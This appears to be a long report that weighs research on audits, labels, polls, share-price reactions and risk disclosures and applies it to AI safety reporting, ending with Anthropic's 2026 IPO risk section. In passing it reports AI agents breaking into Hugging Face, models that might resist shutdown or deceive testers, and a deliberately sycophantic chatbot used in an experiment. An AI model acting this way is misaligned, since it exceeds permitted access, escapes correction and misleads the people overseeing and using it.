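Publishing inspection results works only if inspectors report what they find. Olken's auditors seem to have been fairly honest. Engineers, measuring separately, found less money missing in the villages that the auditors rated better on paperwork. But the auditors worked for the government and did not depend on the villages for income.

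*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in the Indian state of Gujarat that required industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, whose report went to the state regulator.

Auditors have a financial reason to underreport pollution when the plants they inspect hire and pay them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor earns $300 a year from a plant that pollutes more than the law allows, and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If the auditor reports the violation, the plant will probably hire someone else, and the auditor will lose $1,500. If the auditor reports a figure just under the limit, the plant is happy and the regulator has no reason to look further. Duflo and colleagues found that real auditors systematically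 reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher.

The researchers then ran a two-year experiment in which some plants, chosen at random, could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so an auditor gained nothing by pleasing the plant. Independent technicians went back to some plants and repeated the measurements, so false figures could be detected. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their figures were accurate.

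Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully and passed far fewer plants that were breaking the limits. The plants then reduced their pollution, according to Duflo and colleagues. They had only to expect that the regulator would now see the real figures, and no public reaction was needed.

Most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement helped most. All three probably matter, because random assignment does not stop a careless auditor from making up a number, and repeat checks may do little if the plant can still fire an honest auditor. Olken warns that villages that see the same auditors year after year may learn how to bribe them, and he suggests rotating auditors often.

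Publishing the old reports would have made things worse in Gujarat, because people living near a dirty plant would have been told it was clean. The AI developers that named the outside evaluators they had contracted to assess risk presumably chose and paid them too, which is the same conflict of interest the plants had. That doesn't mean the evaluators gave false results, but Gujarat is a reason to ask who selected an AI auditor, who could dismiss it, and whether anyone repeated its tests. Repeating them may be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, since the developer usually controls access to the model.

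### Avoiding what auditors check

Even an honest audit can discourage good practice if it examines some choices more closely than others. Public bodies in Chile can buy goods through an auction or give a contract directly to a supplier. Auctions are more transparent, but they follow more rules, so auditors have more to check. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and detected more than twice as many infractions.

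Even if officials were equally careful in auctions and direct contracts, an auditor who checks more steps in auctions would find more mistakes there. Suppose officials make a mistake in 5% of steps, and an auditor checks 40 steps in an auction and 16 in a direct contract. The auditor will find two mistakes on average in the auction and 0.8 in the direct contract, so the auction looks two and a half times worse. In a 2023 version of their study, Gerardino and colleagues add that procurement officers consider the consequences of such infractions severe.

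The researchers compared public bodies just above and just below cutoffs in an importance score, which should be much alike apart from their exposure to audits. The audits led officials to use fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers write that this goes against the goals of the procurement rules the audits are meant to enforce.

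Something similar may have happened in Java. Auditors there examined the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. These are large increases, since 30% of households had such work on average. Olken suspects that officials who could no longer steal as much cash gave jobs to their families instead, though he describes the evidence as suggestive. Officials may also have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

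Avis and colleagues looked for the same kind of shift in Brazil and didn't find it. After an audit, mayors did not move from one type of corruption to another, or move spending away from the sectors where corruption was most common, though they may have become better at hiding corruption. Auditors examined different government programmes from one audit to the next, so mayors could not predict which would escape scrutiny, whereas officials in Chile could be fairly sure that an auction would get more scrutiny.

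AI companies that publish the most could face the same problem as Chilean officials who hold auctions, because a long system card gives critics more to find fault with. Critics could avoid favoring companies that disclose less by comparing the number of faults with the number of tests a company disclosed, and by asking every company, including those that published nothing, the same questions.

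## Whether users and business customers act on safety information

An AI company that publishes a long list of its model's faults will lose business only if customers switch to another product or use the model less. Customers might instead keep using it and check its answers more carefully. Most studies measure only stated trust or intentions, but a few pay participants according to their choices, which comes closer to real behaviour.

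### Better choices without more use

In the market experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 330 people each made 30 decisions, judging whether a skin mark looked cancerous, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or use one of ten AI systems, and they earned ten pence per correct answer. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Each decision came with ten new systems, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

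Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw how accurate each system had been in testing. Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, as might happen if a developer did well on an easy benchmark. How strongly a high score indicated a good system therefore depended on the proportion of bad systems. The table is calculated from the mix of systems in each group.

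| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | How often a high-scoring system is right | How often a system picked blindly is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 68% |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 45% |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 23% |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. With six bad systems, someone who picked a system blindly would therefore do worse than by working alone, while someone who used the scores would do better.

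When three in ten systems were bad, people who saw the scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than people who did not. When six in ten were bad, they got about 0.8 more right, and when nine in ten were bad, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. The scores led people to better systems when they delegated, but did not detectably change how often people used AI. People who preferred their own judgement mostly kept using it.

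If AI customers behave the same way, honest information will mainly lead them to switch suppliers, with less effect on whether they use AI at all. Even switching may be less common than in the experiment, where one system was as easy to choose as another.

In the market with nine bad systems, another 30 people saw enough information to identify the good one every time. They used AI more than people in the same market who saw only names, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. Delegating every decision would have earned them 147 more coins on average, equivalent to about five more correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suspect that people delegated too little because of overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI. The 57.7% is a rough figure because it comes from 30 people in one kind of market.

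The researchers ensured that the scores were true, which a real customer can't assume. The scores also described performance rather than safety. A wrong guess about a hotel review costs ten pence, and the participant finds out at once, whereas a safety failure may be rare, come late or harm someone else. Even with immediate feedback, people who saw only names learned little in 30 rounds. They overestimated how common bad systems were when there were few, and underestimated it when there were many. Users are unlikely to learn more about a model's safety from their own experience.

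### An exact risk and a vague one

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to safety, because its participants had to weigh the chance of a data leak. In an imaginary online shop, 610 people chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised one worth 35, with 50 coins worth a dollar. The AI needed some of their personal data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more later.

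Some participants learned that the chance of a leak was exactly 30%, while others learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. Each group had a comparison group that faced the same odds of losing the same 30 coins, but through a random surcharge with no leak. Since the money was the same, if people avoided the AI more when the loss came from a leak, they must have disliked the leak itself.

With the exact figure, about half of participants chose the AI whether or not a leak was possible. With the range, 56% chose it when they risked only a surcharge, 42% when their answers to questions about preferences could leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income could leak. The 42% and 34% figures do not differ significantly, but both are significantly lower than 56%.

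Few people had a financial reason to avoid the AI. At a 30% risk, the personalised basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard one. Even at a 50% risk it was worth 20, the same as the standard basket. When the risk was vague, people seem to have imagined a bad case and acted on their dislike of leaks.

So an exact figure might reassure customers more than a vague assurance, even if the figure is bad, as a 30% chance of a leak would be for a real company. The effect may be smaller than it looks, though, because the surcharge group happened to use the AI slightly more with the range than with the exact figure, which widens the gap. Participants also knew the 30% was true because it was a rule of the game.

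Participants could also bid their own coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round. The personalised basket was worth only 15 coins more than the standard one, so nobody should have paid more than 15. Bids averaged close to 15, and people who had already used the AI bid 17.7 on average, more than the label could earn them. The researchers conclude that people strongly want verified privacy. That may be right, but bids could range from 0 to 30, and people who didn't know what to bid might well have chosen the middle.

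People who obtained the label had about 3.8 times the odds of using the AI in the second round. Part of that gap probably arose because the keenest people bid the most and so were more likely to get the label. Customers would probably pay less for a real safety test, because it can only tell them how large the danger is, whereas the label removed the danger completely.

### Warnings that name a fault

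Companies can also describe a fault while people are using the product. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable.

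One group saw no banner above the chat. Another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." Two groups saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these groups also read that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The general notice had no detectable effect. Both specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their rating of its objectivity and their stated likelihood of using it again. These effects were small. The largest, on trust, was 0.18 standard deviations, meaning that about 57% of the people who saw no banner trusted the chatbot more than the average person who saw that warning.

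The warnings did not detectably change how sure people were after the conversation that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. People who saw the warnings also felt just as understood and cared for as those who did not, and Ibrahim and colleagues think flattery may work through this feeling even when people know about the flattery.

The result doesn't quite prove that warnings fail. The researchers decided in advance to treat a benefit as negligible only if the data ruled out an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. The most detailed warning met that test for willingness to make amends, where its benefit was at most 0.09, but the specific warnings could have helped by as much as 0.19 or 0.20 on people's belief that they were right.

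A company that adds such a warning may therefore lose some of its users' trust without protecting them much. Someone could read that a model often gets tax law wrong, think less of the model, and still file the return it drafted. The experiment supports the idea that specific information changes opinions more than general information does, but it did not test a safety pledge, because its general notice made no promise about safety. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone came back to the chatbot.

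### Certificates and trust labels

Few customers will read a system card, so several researchers have tested labels that reduce an audit to a symbol. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues used an existing Swiss label in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). To get it, a company must pass an audit against 35 criteria, such as encrypting data in transit, and a separate committee checks the auditors' report. The label lasts three years, and the company is audited twice in that time.

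In Scharowski and colleagues' survey of 302 people, the label raised trust in six imaginary uses of AI and willingness to use them. The increase was larger for high-stakes uses (medical diagnosis, hiring and loans) than for choosing music, planning a route or comparing prices. The same people rated the AI with and without the label, so many could probably guess what the researchers hoped to find. Scharowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people behave in real life as they do in such scenarios. Incerti's comparison of corruption experiments gives good reason to doubt that, since it found a large effect in surveys but an effect of about zero in elections.

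Certificates probably persuade people more than pledges do. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, asked 203 Germans to judge AI applications whose certification differed in several features, and estimated how much each feature added to trust. The organisation that issued the certificate mattered most, while how often it was renewed and which criteria it covered mattered moderately. A code of conduct, which is close to a safety pledge, and a certificate that the company awarded to itself hardly mattered.

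Participants' trust also depended on what the certificate covered. For high-risk uses, they trusted a certificate for the application itself more than one for the company's development process or management. For low-risk uses, they put the most trust in a certificate for the management system. For example, patients might want to know that someone had tested a diagnostic tool, while people choosing a music app might be content to know that the company was well run.

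Kahdan and colleagues measured only how trustworthy the applications seemed. A more direct test would show some customers a safety pledge and others an audited result, then record which product each group bought.

A safety label from an unfamiliar issuer may have little effect on users. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, except among those who trusted the institution behind the seal. People most wanted seals showing that a system had been verified, but understood these least. Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about whether a central body should issue AI labels. One thought this was necessary to stop companies from each inventing their own labels, while another remark was that only a correct result mattered.

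*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which a simple certification label increased people's trust in AI and their intention to use it, and a label that also listed principles of trustworthy AI increased both further. The list is hardly more specific than a plain seal, though, since "fairness" doesn't identify a test or a result. People interviewed by Scharowski and colleagues also pointed out that "fairness" can mean different things.

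The first of the three experiments had 128 participants after the researchers removed 38, almost a quarter of the original group, who had agreed with the statement "I have never used a smartphone." Removing inattentive participants is normal practice, but a label on a real product also has to work for people who aren't reading carefully.

### When an unlabelled product looks suspicious

A label may also change how people see products without one. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with one that graded data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. People trusted products with higher grades more and said they would pay extra for them. They trusted the unlabelled products about as much as they later trusted those with an intermediate grade.

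Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, repeated this with 100 people, more realistic product pictures and a grade for overall trustworthiness. People's intention to use the product also rose with the grade. Their opinions of the brand did not change, so a poor grade might not do much harm to a company's other products. However, the brands were imaginary, so nobody had any loyalty to them.

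Pfeuffer's participants gave unlabelled products middling scores, which looks like the weak scepticism that Jin and colleagues found in their laboratory game. But the comparison is imperfect, because the participants rated those products before they had seen a label and so had no reason to think that a company was hiding anything.

De Almeida and colleagues found that people trusted an unlabelled AI system less, and were less inclined to use it, after they had seen a labelled one. Customers may therefore think worse of a company for not disclosing only when they know that other companies do. A shop or app store that displayed safety grades side by side might put more pressure on companies that don't disclose than any single company's disclosure could.

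All the label studies measured ratings or stated intentions. None recorded whether people later used a labelled system or paid more for it.

### Restaurant grades and website seals

Restaurant hygiene grades are an older example of how customers react to ratings they see in everyday life. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display them in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

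Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, disputed the claim that restaurant grading reduced illness. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that illness then fell even in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Their argument concerns illness, so diners may still have preferred restaurants with better grades. Erlei and colleagues, reviewing this research, still count restaurants as a case where a visible report card improved practice and influenced customers' choices.

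A restaurant grade is easier to use than an AI safety report because customers see it on the door while deciding where to eat, and every restaurant nearby has one. Erlei and colleagues caution that most of the favourable evidence on disclosure comes from products that are fairly simple to regulate. An inspector can measure a refrigerator's temperature in a minute, but a model that refuses a dangerous request may comply when someone rewords it.

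Labels that companies choose to apply for can even mislead. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites certified by TRUSTe, a well-known privacy certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. The certifiers did little checking, and dishonest sites have more to gain than honest ones from looking trustworthy.

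Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are dishonest. If 20 of the dishonest sites and 180 of the honest ones get the seal, 10% of the sites with a seal are dishonest, compared with under 4% of the rest. A shopper who looked for the seal would be worse off than one who avoided it. In the market experiment, the high accuracy score helped people because a bad system was only a third as likely as a good one to have it. Bad AI systems must also be less likely than good ones to get a certificate for it to help, and that probably won't be true of a label that any company can buy.

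### What people say in polls

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* reports that 72% of 1,000 US adults surveyed online on 18 August 2026 said they supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Among people who used AI every day, 78% did. The sample was not random, so the six-point gap may not mean much, but daily users were at least as likely as everyone else to support slowing down.

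They still used AI every day. Someone can sensibly want a rule that binds every company and keep using the product until the rule exists, because one person who gives up a chatbot loses a useful tool without slowing any company down. Daily users were also more likely to worry about the costs of a pause. Among them, 46% said competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, compared with 33% of all adults.

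Among people who supported a pause, 21% most wanted it to address data privacy and security, 20% named safety or loss of control, and 23% named no specific concern. A detailed result on a hacking test probably means little to people in that last group.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* also found strong demand but limited knowledge. In the poll, 89% of adults supported making AI companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported an independent review before release. Asked whether they would trust the US government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

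People may want companies to publish test results mainly so that somebody else, such as a regulator or a journalist, can read them.

### Why growing user numbers prove little

ChatGPT's stated number of weekly users reached 1.2 billion in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a few weeks after the long reports on the incident. That figure alone is not enough to conclude that customers did not care.

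That conclusion doesn't follow from the number, because nobody knows how many weekly users ChatGPT would have had without the reports. If it would have had 1.25 billion, the reports drove away 50 million people even as the total kept growing, but if it would have had 1.15 billion, the publicity brought in 50 million.

OpenAI released its reports to everyone at the same time, so researchers can't compare users who had them with users who didn't yet, as they could with towns in Brazil's audit lottery. Other AI companies don't make a good comparison group either, because news of one company's accident may make people more nervous about all of them or send its customers to a rival.

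A weekly total also doesn't show how people use the product or which of them had heard of the incident. Someone who stops uploading medical records but still asks for recipes counts as one user before and after. A better study could follow the same users and compare those who read about the incident with those who did not, though people who read technology news were probably different to begin with. An AI company could also run an experiment by showing a random group of its users a short summary of an incident report and tracking what they do over the following month.

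### Business customers

All the experiments described here tested individuals, mostly with small sums or imaginary products, so they are weaker evidence about companies that buy AI. A company can assign someone to read a system card and may have to answer to its own customers if the product fails, which should make it more responsive than an ordinary user. But it also usually has more to lose by switching.

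Public documents show little about how companies weigh safety information when they choose an AI supplier. Just Capital reviewed 1,002 of the largest US-based companies and found that 498 disclosed nothing on any of nine AI issues. Only 14% had a policy or principles that mentioned human oversight of AI, and 10% had one on preventing harm, deception or manipulation. None of the nine issues is how a company chooses its AI supplier, so even disclosure on all nine would not show whether safety information affects that choice. Many of these statements would be safety pledges, so companies that buy AI may publish much the same kind of promise as the companies that sell it.

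Cancellations can be misleading evidence of whether customers act on safety information. A company that drops an AI supplier a month after an incident report may have found a cheaper model, or its contract may have ended. It may still cite safety in a press release because that sounds better than price. A company that stays may also have responded to the report, for example by keeping the model away from customer data or by demanding compensation if an agent causes damage.

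Contract dates could help separate these explanations. Most buyers will have set their renewal date long before anyone knew about an incident, so customers due to renew in the weeks before the report should be much like those due in the weeks after it. If noticeably more of the later group left, the report would be a plausible cause, unless a rival had released a better model or the supplier had raised its prices in the same weeks.

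## Whether investors act on specific risk disclosures

Investors have a clearer reason than most customers to read a safety disclosure, because a serious accident can cost them money even if they never use the product. Large funds also pay people to read company documents. And investors' reactions are easier to measure, since share prices start to move soon after news comes out.

### How to measure a reaction in the share price

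An event study compares a share's return (the percentage change in its price, plus any dividend) around the day of some news with the return it would probably have had anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − return predicted from the market.

The prediction usually comes from the share's own past:

predicted return = a + b × market return.

Here a is the share's usual return when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly the share follows the market. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2 for an AI company that reports a break-in by its agents. Its shares fall 3% that day while the market falls 1%. The predicted return is −1.2%, so the abnormal return is −1.8%. If the company is worth $500 billion, the abnormal loss is $9 billion.

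A single event rarely proves much. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, an abnormal drop of 1.8% or more will happen by chance on nearly one day in five. Across 100 unrelated events, the average abnormal return would have a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, so an average drop of 1.8% would be very hard to explain by chance.

Investors, like the voters in Brazil's audited towns, react mainly to surprises. If they already expected a bad safety result, the abnormal return when it is disclosed will be about zero, even if they care a lot about safety.

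### Counting the details in annual reports

Since December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has required listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Companies decide how much detail to give, and the SEC often finds that they give too little. One of its reviewers told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that its note on how economic conditions might affect its pension fund was "too broad and generic."

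Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured this kind of detail in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. Their software counted names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, times, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the number of words. For example, "Our business in China depends on Microsoft" has two such details in seven words, while "One of our regional businesses depends on a single supplier" has none. The average risk section had about five such details per 100 words. Accounting students' ratings of a sample of the sections agreed moderately well with the software's (a correlation of 0.51).

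The researchers then measured the size of each share's abnormal return over the three days around the filing, ignoring its direction because a detailed account of a risk can alarm investors or relieve them. The average move was 4%. Companies whose risk sections were one standard deviation more specific had moves about 0.08 percentage points larger. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a move of $408 million instead of $400 million. Trading also rose by about 2%, though this is significant only at the 10% level.

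The effect is very small, but an annual report contains a great deal besides risks, and investors have usually seen the year's profits before it comes out. The bigger worry is that companies with specific disclosures may differ from those with vague ones in other ways. To test this, Hope and colleagues checked whether companies' 2006 specificity scores predicted larger price moves in 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required a risk section, and found that they did not. This makes it less likely that companies with specific disclosures simply have more volatile shares, though it can't rule out every such difference.

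The finding probably doesn't apply well to AI developers. It held only among companies that reported no spending on research and development, and every leading AI developer spends heavily on research. The difference between companies with and without research spending was significant for trading but not for prices. Companies that did spend on research also wrote vaguer risk sections, probably because details help competitors.

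The software's count would also be a poor measure of AI safety statements. Sums of money and dates mattered most to investors, but the software didn't count plain numbers or product names. If a company wrote that its newest model refused 97% of 1,200 dangerous requests, the software would count only the 97%, whether or not anyone could check it.

Analysts also seem to have benefited from the detail. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to give a main, an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation of each share for the following year. An analyst who understands a company's risks should set the optimistic and pessimistic figures further apart the more uncertain the share price is.

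Hope and colleagues examined 627 sets of share price forecasts for companies whose risk disclosures were in the most specific or least specific fifth. The price a year later was typically about 20% away from the main forecast. A wider gap between the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts went with a bigger miss for companies with specific disclosures, but had no clear relation to the miss for those with vague ones. The evidence comes from one bank, and the companies chose how specific to be, but it suggests that shareholders could benefit from details they don't read themselves if an analyst reads them.

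### The same safety record in a new place

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law that required listed mine owners to disclose serious safety violations in their quarterly and annual reports. Owners also had to notify investors through an SEC filing within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order from inspectors, which is more serious than an ordinary citation.

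The federal mine-safety agency had published its inspection results online since 2000, usually within 24 hours, so investors could normally find the same news there before it appeared in an SEC filing. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) used this overlap to study how the place of publication matters when the information is the same, in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*.

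One study compared mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. After the disclosure law took effect, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% in the first group relative to the second. The two groups had followed similar trends before, and both had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that covered every mine. Output per hour in the coal mines also fell by about 7%, at an estimated cost to the owners of 0.9% of their revenue. This drop in output is a good sign that managers changed how people worked, because better paperwork alone would not slow mining.

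The table shows how share prices moved after danger orders. The figure for the period before the law is calculated from the others, which come from Christensen and colleagues.

| What investors could see | Days measured | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Danger order on the agency's website only, before the law | 5 | +0.13% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Danger order on the website and in an SEC filing | 5 | −0.70% |
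| Any SEC filing about a danger order | 2 | −0.41% |
| A company's first such filing, if it made several | 2 | −2.02% |
| Its later filings | 2 | −0.55% |

Investors reacted to the filing and apparently not to the website. They reacted most strongly to a company's first filing, as one would expect if it told many of them something new.

The website was easy to overlook. It ranked about 54,500th among US websites by traffic and listed violations by mine, so shareholders had to work out which mines a company owned. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the researchers call SEC filings "effectively the billboards of the financial community." Mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much when a danger order appeared in a filing as well as on the website. Funds that describe themselves as socially responsible reacted most, but they held only about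 0.3% of the average company's shares, so they are unlikely to have moved the price by themselves.

The price results are weaker than the injury results, and most are significant only at the 10% level. The comparison of prices before and after the law also has no control group, because companies without listed shares have no share price. Investors may have paid more attention to mine safety after 29 people died, regardless of where the orders were published.

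Share prices may not be the main reason managers acted, either. About three quarters of the companies never had to file a notice of a danger order, and a fall of less than half a percent is a mild punishment. Once a violation is in the company's own financial report, its executives can no longer plausibly claim not to have known about it. As with the workplace-safety press releases, wider publicity may have influenced managers partly through people other than investors.

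Moving an AI test result from a system card on the developer's website to its annual report might get more attention from investors than reporting the result more precisely. But the mine records came from government inspectors, and the law applied to every listed mine owner. An AI developer that chose which of its own results to put in its annual report would give investors less reliable information in a place where they are more likely to believe it.

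### Vague climate promises

Outsiders can compare a company's climate statements with its emissions, so climate reporting offers a way to test whether investors would be right to discount vague promises. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, trained a language model to sort the climate statements in 14,584 annual reports that large companies around the world published between 2010 and 2020. They measured cheap talk by comparing the numbers of imprecise and precise statements.

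Companies with vaguer climate promises tended to have higher emissions and a greater risk to their reputations. An investor who treated vague promises as a mild warning would have been right on average. This correlation doesn't show that vague writing causes emissions or that the companies were dishonest. A cement maker, for example, has more emissions than a software company and may also find it harder to promise a precise cut.

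Joining voluntary disclosure schemes did not solve the problem of cheap talk, but companies wrote less of it when investor initiatives pressed them directly. In an article for PRI, an international network of investors, the researchers explain that they chose to study annual reports partly because these are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate than they have in a separate sustainability report.

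Nobody can run quite the same test on AI developers yet, because model safety has no measure equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide. Counting incidents would make the developers that report the most look the least safe.

### Cyberattacks that companies hid

Unlike the mine owners, who had to disclose, a hacked company can often keep quiet. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% after the disclosed attacks and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered.

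Part of the gap of almost three points probably arises because companies hid their worst attacks, which would have cost them more however the news came out. Investors may also have punished companies for dishonesty. The researchers favour the first explanation and conclude that companies under-report attacks.

An example with partly invented numbers shows why a company might hide a severe attack. Suppose the attack would cut the company's value by 3% if the company disclosed it, and by 3.6% if the company hid it and outsiders found out. If the chance of discovery is 50%, hiding the attack costs 1.8% on average, so a company that cares only about its share price will hide it. Disclosing costs less only if the chance of discovery is above 83%. If investors punished concealment so harshly that discovery cost 10%, disclosing would cost less at any chance above 30%.

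The study also can't include attacks that nobody discovered. Any future study of share prices after AI incidents will have the same gap, and it is likely to be wider, because the evidence that a model deceived its testers is on the developer's own servers, whereas a stolen customer database may turn up for sale. If developers mostly disclose their milder incidents, small share price movements afterwards will make investors seem to care less about AI safety than they do.

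Amir and colleagues urged regulators to consider tighter disclosure rules. Listed US companies must now report material cybersecurity incidents, and CNA notes that the report has to cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely financial effect. The rule may not cover alarming behaviour that an AI company finds in testing if no data leaked and investors lost nothing.

### Listed and unlisted AI developers

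Two large listed companies have disclosed their own AI testing incidents, Meta on 5 August 2026 and Google in the second half of September. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how either company's share price reacted. Any reaction would be hard to interpret because both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so even a worrying AI incident threatens only part of their value.

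If the daily abnormal return of such a company has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, its price would have to move by about 3% before a researcher could be reasonably confident that the move wasn't due to chance. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $60 billion, and few investors would expect a single test incident to cost that much. If the price hardly moved, investors might have ignored the incident, or they might have thought it cost the company $10 billion.

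Researchers could pool such incidents, as Christensen and colleagues did with mines, but there are still too few. Ordinary risk sections also contain little to study, because many of the largest listed companies acknowledged none of the AI risks that the MIT FutureTech researchers looked for.

OpenAI was not listed when its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it had no daily share price that could fall. Its valuation becomes public mainly when it negotiates with new investors, as it reportedly did in September 2026. That valuation is a poor measure of how investors reacted to the incident, because it also reflects months of sales growth, new products and changes in the wider market. It is also negotiated only with investors who still want to buy. If enough of them remained, the price would not show that others had walked away because of the incident report.

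### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, investors had to price a company that had described its own dangers at length. Its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, came out on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

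The length of a risk section is weak evidence of how detailed it is. Hope and colleagues found that between 2006 and 2011, risk sections grew longer faster than they gained specific details. Other research on US filings has found that courts and regulators are less likely to fault long, vague risk sections, which may give companies a legal reason to write them.

Anthropic's prospectus contains both general warnings and a checkable example. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. These warnings contain no date or test result, and Anthropic had published similar ones for years. The checkable example, described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, is an attack in September 2025. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 organisations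 and succeeded in a few cases.

Experts disagreed about how much the warnings meant. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, said that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton School replied, in effect, that Anthropic's were different because the company was asking investors to fund a race in which the technology might outpace the safeguards.

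The disclosures did not put buyers off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on 19 November, their first day of trading, although US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

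These prices don't show whether the risk section mattered. An event study needs a price from before the news, and Anthropic had no listed shares before it published its warnings. By the first day of trading, investors had known about the warnings for more than three weeks. The 17% rise mostly shows that the company and its banks set the offer price below what other buyers would pay.

Changes in Anthropic's valuation could support opposite conclusions about whether the warnings affected investors. In early October, before the prospectus came out, people were discussing a value of $2 trillion. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others, so the warnings might seem to have cost it $500 billion. But the shares opened at $111.50, which put the value back at about $2 trillion, as if the warnings had made no difference. In the meantime,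 investors had also learned that the company's revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter, that it had made an operating loss, and that it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing.

Even investors who take the warnings seriously have little direct power over Anthropic. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Public investors can only sell their shares or refuse to buy them. Selling could still influence managers by lowering the price of the shares they own, as Christensen and colleagues suggest for mines. But the founders cannot sell for up to a year after the listing, so a brief fall in the price would cause them only unrealized losses.

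On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a safety pledge rather than a checkable disclosure, because it names no test that would show whether the company had waited long enough. Investors will be able to learn more from a delayed release, because a delay costs the company revenue.

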